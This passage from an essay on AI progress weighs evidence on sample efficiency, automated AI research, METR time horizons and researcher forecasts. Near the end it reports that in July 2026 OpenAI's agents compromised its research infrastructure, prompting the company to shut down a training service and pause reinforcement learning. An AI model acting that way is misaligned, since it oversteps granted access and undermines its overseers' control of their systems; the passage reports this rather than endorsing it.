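Sutskever thinks this suggests that something is missing. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever compares today's models to the first student, but with even more practice. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, whereas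 a student who attempts ten problems a day for ten years makes 36,500.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to models, because a child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Models can also learn quickly within a single session, as GPT-6 Astra did with the ARC-AGI-3 games. They are mainly weak at the slower learning that changes their parameters.

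A model's need for many training examples limits research more in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, a developer can generate millions of practice problems. But a doctor studying a disease with 300 known patients has only 300 examples, so a model that needs thousands will be of little help.

### Judging which questions are worth asking

Research judgement is hard to train for much the same reason. Reinforcement learning works best with many attempts and quick scores, but a supervisor may see only thirty projects through from idea to result in a career, and may wait years to find out whether an idea was any good. People somehow learn from so few projects and such slow feedback.

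METR tested something close to this ability by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which its own researchers then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the researchers found none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful. METR's researchers know which evaluations they need, so they are good judges of usefulness, but they may prefer designs that resemble their own.

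People still make most of these choices at OpenAI. The best evidence is OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) also sorts the text that the company's coding agents produce by type of work, and finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share. That figure proves little by itself, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines.

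### Experiments that take time

A machine with excellent judgement would still have to wait for results. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that cells and animals can only grow so fast, and that in particle physics even a superintelligence might achieve little without data from a bigger accelerator. He still expects powerful AI to speed up biology about tenfold.

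The effect of waiting is easy to calculate. If a share s of a project's time can't be shortened and everything else becomes a times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / a)

Suppose a three-year doctorate in biology includes one year of waiting for cells to grow. Doing the other two years' work ten times as fast would cut the total to 14.4 months, making the whole doctorate 2.5 times as fast. If that work took no time at all, the doctorate would still take 12 months, which is 3 times as fast.

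A laboratory can avoid some of the waiting by running experiments side by side. In the melting-point example, ten tests in sequence were enough to find the right degree between 0 and 1,000. At two weeks per test, they would take 20 weeks. Testing every degree at once would take two weeks but need about a thousand samples. A laboratory with enough money can often save time this way, but not when the subjects are patients or when nobody can design the second experiment before seeing the first result.

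In 2025 the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse announced Robin, a system that searched the literature on a common cause of blindness, suggested drugs to test on eye cells, analysed the results and proposed the next experiments. People carried out the laboratory work. One of Robin's suggestions, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, looked promising in tests on cells, but only trials in patients can show whether it helps them see. Those trials take years, however quickly a system can suggest a drug.

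### AI that improves AI

AI research needs no cells or patients, so some people expect machines to speed it up first and then discover whatever else superintelligence requires. This is Good's argument from 1965, and OpenAI now treats it as a plan. In September, OpenAI reported that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

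OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for work without such help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. This spending shows how much researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

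METR tried to measure that speed at Anthropic. Its central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration.

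Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released.

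Even a real doubling would not prove that the process will become self-reinforcing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three stages: better AI does more research work, more research work speeds up research as a whole, and faster research produces better AI. The outcome depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before. If the first round adds 10 points of capability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each later round instead adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, the tenth round alone adds about 52 points.

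Davidson thinks METR's findings make full automation of AI research look much closer, but only moderately raise the chance of a runaway acceleration afterwards. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage of it could slow progress later even though it hasn't yet. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, in which case even clever work on small ones would not find them.

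### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of progress towards such automation is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

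Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, reported the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

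The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model works. A model doesn't necessarily have an even chance at every task of that length. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

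### From 27 hours to a doctorate

A doctorate takes about 8,000 hours if it lasts four years at 2,000 hours a year. Starting from 27 hours, a horizon has to grow 296-fold to reach that, which takes

log₂(8,000 / 27) = 8.2 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 30 months, which gives a date of May 2029. The date depends heavily on which measured doubling time one uses. *Time Horizon 1.1* is the source of the other three doubling times here.

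| Doubling time | Models it describes | Months from 27 to 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | released since 2024 | 24 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | 30 |
| 131 days | released since 2023 | 35 |
| 196 days | released since 2019 | 53 |

If the starting point were off by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only about four months, so the pace matters far more. But this is arithmetic rather than a forecast, because nobody has measured whether the trend continues anywhere near 8,000 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty was steadier, but only up to the longest tasks tested.

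Even short-term forecasts have been difficult. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at around 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction already seemed much too low. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

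The calculation also assumes that a doctorate is a single 8,000-hour task. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A thesis built from three loosely connected papers of 2,000 hours each would need a horizon of only 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, away. In mathematics, OpenAI's model has already produced publishable results from a single prompt. But a thesis that depends on what the candidate learned from two years of failed experiments is much closer to one long task.

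Most importantly, METR's tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from such tests with horizons from OpenAI's records of real work, both at a success rate of 80%. For the most capable models, the horizon extrapolated from tests is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's records, which implies a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes. Getting from 12 minutes to 8,000 hours would take 15.3 doublings, or 55 months at METR's pace, but Naam finds that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly.

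This comparison is probably too harsh. Some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers give agents may be impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Researchers also tend to give agents harder work as they improve, which hides some of the improvement. The gap is still large, and it is widest where a thesis outside mathematics would need the most help.

### Three expectations about what comes next

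Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect automated AI research to supply whatever is missing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario they published in 2025.

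The best objection is that automated research improves what it can measure. A program can test whether a new training method causes forgetting by teaching a model something new and then checking its old skills. It can also count how many examples the model needed. Automated research might therefore find a method of continual learning fairly quickly. It may take years to tell whether research judgement is good, so running more experiments per day helps much less with improving it.

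Others expect machines to need a new way of learning. Sutton wants agents that learn from their own experience, LeCun wants models that learn from video by predicting summaries, and Sutskever thinks researchers have yet to find the principle that lets people generalise so well. The score of zero for memory storage and the enormous amounts of training data support their view. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end.

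The main reason to doubt such claims is their history. In 2024 *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* examined whether language models could reason carefully about unfamiliar problems. Models then did badly at rearranging coloured blocks, and almost always failed when researchers disguised the wording. The post argued that if more scale and better tools couldn't fix this, dangerous AGI was at least one major breakthrough away. A few months later OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did much better on both versions, and the post's author changed their mind. It is still hard to say whether a breakthrough was needed, because that reinforcement learning could be called either a new method or more of the same.

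A commenter on the same post suggested that language models might search for better designs and find one that replaces them. If so, those who expect a new method and those who expect automated research could both be right. They would disagree only about how good today's models must become before they can find the new method.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a third view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think how quickly people and organisations change will determine when the effects arrive. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work. The difference between 79% and 25% at OpenAI doesn't quite demonstrate this, because a program can test code too, but METR's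 trial of evaluation design does support it.

An organisation can also slow its own research, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August it added restrictions on its Astra models, and within a week the computing power for that class of model fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the restrictions changed what the company worked on more than how much it did.

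The strongest reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI research needs very little from the outside world. An AI company can give its researchers a new tool the same day, while a hospital may take years to adopt one. Their argument is also mostly about when AI will transform society, and a superintelligence could exist inside a company well before it changed much outside. Open-ended work is the harder problem for anyone who expects rapid automation, though METR's results suggest models are improving at that too.

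### What surveys of researchers can settle

The most quoted survey comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of respondents worked at universities, so the leading companies had less weight. The wording matters even more, because a respondent could take "current approaches" to mean bigger text predictors or to include reinforcement learning and tools. The panel published its report in March, only two months after DeepSeek released R1.

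*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) shows how much a question's wording can change forecasts. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered questions about when machines would outperform people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that by 2116 they could fully automate every *occupation*. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

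Forecasts since then have often moved towards earlier dates, but many come from small groups. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, introduced its questions with the statement that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends continued. Lifland and five colleagues now expect a more demanding milestone in 2027. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had until recently given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected the fastest AI progress of the six.
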